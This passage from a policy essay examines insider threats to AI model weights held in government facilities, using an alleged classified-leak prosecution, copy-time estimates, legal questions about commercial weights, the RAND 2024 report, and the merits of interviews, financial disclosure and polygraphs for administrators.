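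On January 22 a grand jury charged him with five counts of transmitting national defence information and one of retaining it. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, put the maximum sentence at 10 years per count in *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention of Classified National Defense* and quoted a message he allegedly sent the reporter on the day of his arrest: "I'm going quiet for a bit". He is believed to be the first person charged with leaking to the press in President Trump's second term, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *DOD contractor charged with leaking classified documents to reporter* (2026).

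He has pleaded not guilty, WMAR reported. CBS News' *Maryland contractor accused of mishandling government information remains in custody* reports that at a short hearing, his lawyers said they were not ready to argue for his release and consented to his detention. The judge left them free to ask again later, but had not yet set a date for another hearing.

The public evidence shows almost nothing that a record check could have found. The filings and coverage describe no debts, earlier arrests, suspicious travel or payments from the reporter. CP24's *Possible leaker to Washington Post told officers he ‘mishandled classified information’* (2026) reports that prosecutors said the defendant had long followed the rules until October 2025. Prosecutors also said he told investigators that he was angry about "recent government activity". His lawyers pointed out that nobody had accused him of misusing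 information earlier in his decades of cleared work.

The government may hold vetting information that it has not published. But if the allegations are true, a man with a clean record and about thirty years of Top Secret access began leaking within weeks of passing a course on why not to leak. In that case, the useful warning sign was that an administrator was opening and printing reports he did not need.

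### How model weights differ from reports

Prosecutors argued that Perez-Lugones should stay in custody because he could pass on what he remembered. Two judges rejected prosecutors' similar argument about Brinksman in October, according to *CIA Contractor Facing Espionage Act Charge Is Out On Bail* (Gosztola, 2026). Brinksman must wear a location monitor, have no contact with the journalist and accept monitoring software on any computer he uses.

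Nobody can memorise the weights of a large AI model. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up about a terabyte. A thief has to move or copy that data, which gives a facility a better chance of noticing or blocking the theft than if someone memorised a few lines of an intelligence report.

But one successful copy of a model's weights may be all a buyer needs, so investigators who waited for a second theft might be too late to protect the model. The FBI could watch Perez-Lugones for four weeks because each alleged leak involved only one report.

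The time needed to copy a terabyte depends on the connection's speed. The figures in the table are for a transfer that runs continuously at the stated speed.

| Connection speed | Time to move one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |

The Department of Homeland Security takes an average of 13 days to review an alert. In that time, an unrestricted 10-gigabit connection could transfer a terabyte about 1,400 times. This comparison only illustrates the time scales, since copying data would not trigger a continuous vetting alert. A facility therefore cannot rely on a vetting office to interrupt a theft.

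Agencies keep classified networks apart from the internet, control transfers between systems and limit the use of removable storage. A facility can also cap how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. Normal use of a model sends out mostly text, which takes up very little space, so a low cap need not interfere much with the work.

A cap helps only if someone responds in time, and it doesn't stop anyone from copying the weights to a physical drive. Administrators also need to move weights when they install a new version or replace a server. A second person should have to approve each of those transfers, and the system should automatically stop any unapproved transfer. Analysts could then investigate before the weights left the building.

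### Whether commercial weights count as protected information

OpenAI made this kind of arrangement in January 2025, when it agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which a contractor runs for the Department of Energy. The developer in such a deal depends on administrators it did not hire.

Commercial weights do not become classified just because they are valuable. Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. An official must also find that disclosure could damage national security. A developer that sells access to the same model worldwide still owns the weights, and the government controls only its own copy.

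The answer could change if an agency trained its copy further on classified reports. Models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data, so the agency would have good reason to classify the new weights. An agency would also normally treat ordinary weights as classified while they were on a classified machine, at least until someone reviewed them for release, so a copy there could have much stricter protection than the same file elsewhere.

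Unclassified weights can still have legal protection. Peter Williams pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets, although his lawyer called the stolen tools unclassified commercial products. Weights could be trade secrets too. The section of the Espionage Act used against Perez-Lugones covers information "relating to the national defense", and its wording does not require classification. It is uncertain whether a court would apply that phrase to a general-purpose commercial model.

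Those laws mainly punish theft after it happens. The monitoring rules for contractors are narrower. DCSA's *ISL 2016-02* (2016), a letter to industry, counts harm to a contractor's own information as an insider threat only if the harm affects the contractor's duty to protect classified information. A company could meet that standard on its classified network without monitoring a separate server that holds unclassified weights. An agency or developer that wants such a server monitored should require it in the contract.

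The developer would probably not learn of an alert about one of the customer's administrators either. DCSA deals with the administrator and sometimes with the employer's security officer, and the reporting rules for cleared companies do not entitle a software supplier to the information. This is reasonable because an alert may be private or mistaken, and the developer has no role in deciding whether the person keeps a clearance.

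A contract could give the developer some protection without revealing private details. The customer could agree to suspend an administrator's access to the weights when a serious concern arises and tell the developer only that it had changed the list of approved administrators. It could also promise to report any suspected copying within hours. The developer would still have to trust the customer to decide which concerns were serious.

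### What followed RAND's 2024 report

Much of the current discussion of these protections goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. It described 38 ways someone might steal weights and proposed five levels of security, ranging from one that should stop amateurs to one that should withstand the most capable states. Its recommendations included keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and running an insider threat programme.

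Some developers and officials have since acted on similar ideas. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger security for its most capable models at the time, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights and a rule that two people authorise certain access. But it had just narrowed its security standard, which no longer required protection against employees who already had access to the systems that processed the weights, and that exception covers much of the risk from a system administrator.

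The government's approach has been less settled. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 would have put export controls on the weights of some of the largest unpublished models. In May the department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. In July the White House's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies among those leading the work. Such standards could require monitoring and limits on transfers regardless of the weights' legal status.

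### Additions to vetting

A facility that holds such weights might need only a few dozen administrators with direct access to them. Extra vetting that would be too expensive for all of cleared industry could be affordable for a group of that size.

Regular interviews would restore a check on Top Secret holders that was lost when reinvestigations ended. An investigator could ask an administrator about a change in circumstances before it appeared in any record, and could speak to colleagues who had seen the administrator reading unrelated files. The Department of Defense priced a follow-up interview at $550 in 2013, so interviewing 100 administrators yearly would have cost $55,000 a year, though good interviews that included colleagues would cost more.

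There is little evidence that interviews catch leakers. Snowden's reinvestigation failed partly because nobody spoke to the right people, but this does not show that better interviews would have stopped him. In Perez-Lugones's case, an interviewer in the summer of 2025 might have heard nothing, or only that he was unhappy with the government, which is a lawful opinion. Interviews should therefore focus on conduct, or administrators will reasonably see them as political tests.

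A financial disclosure form might have helped detect someone like Williams, who bought a $1.5 million house while selling his employer's tools. He could have lied on the form, but a reviewer could have compared it with property records and his pay.

Money was not the main motive for most of the recent offenders in Herbig's study, and the forms would do little about people who leak for a cause or a relationship. Collecting this information also creates a security risk. Hackers stole vetting files in the 2015 breaches at the Office of Personnel Management, and a foreign recruiter could use a file listing the debts and assets of everyone with access to valuable weights. The agency should collect only what it needs and keep the forms off the facility's own network.

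The evidence against polygraphs is stronger. The National Research Council reviewed the research in 2003 and gave an example with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail almost 1,600 innocent people. A stricter standard for failing someone would reduce that number to about 40, but eight of the ten spies would pass. The council concluded that the test was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening employees.

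Some intelligence agencies use polygraphs because people sometimes admit things during one that they would not write on a form, and because the prospect of one may deter others. But a false result can hold up a loyal administrator's career for months, and a pass can give managers unjustified confidence. Federal law also prevents most private employers from requiring the test, with exceptions for some national security contractors. A small team looking after model weights would probably do better to spend the money on monitoring and a second approver for transfers.

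The strongest case is for sharing information faster between monitoring and vetting staff. Teixeira's leaks might have ended months earlier if the people who already knew about his behaviour had reported it properly, which would have required no new data source.

Vetting staff and the monitoring team could share information with each other. If vetting staff found a serious unexplained payment, they could ask the monitoring team to review the administrator's recent data transfers. If the monitoring team found an attempt to copy weights, it could suspend access at once and tell DCSA the same day. This would require secure links between systems, which DCSA has struggled to build, and analysts on duty whenever the weights were accessible.

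The main danger is that harmless mistakes would damage careers. According to Collins, nearly 60 percent of the violations DCSA recorded in 2025 were "data spills", in which classified information appeared on an unclassified system. Many were probably accidents. Sending every small slip to an adjudicator would add to the backlog and give administrators a reason to hide errors. An analyst who knew about someone's debts might also see a routine backup as suspicious.

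A workable rule would separate the decision to suspend access from the decision about clearance. The facility could suspend an administrator's access to the weights within minutes of a suspicious transfer, on full pay and without a mark on their record, while someone checked the work order. It would refer the case to vetting staff only if the work order didn't explain the transfer. The administrator might lose an afternoon's work over a false alarm, but that is much easier to put right than a lost clearance or a stolen model.
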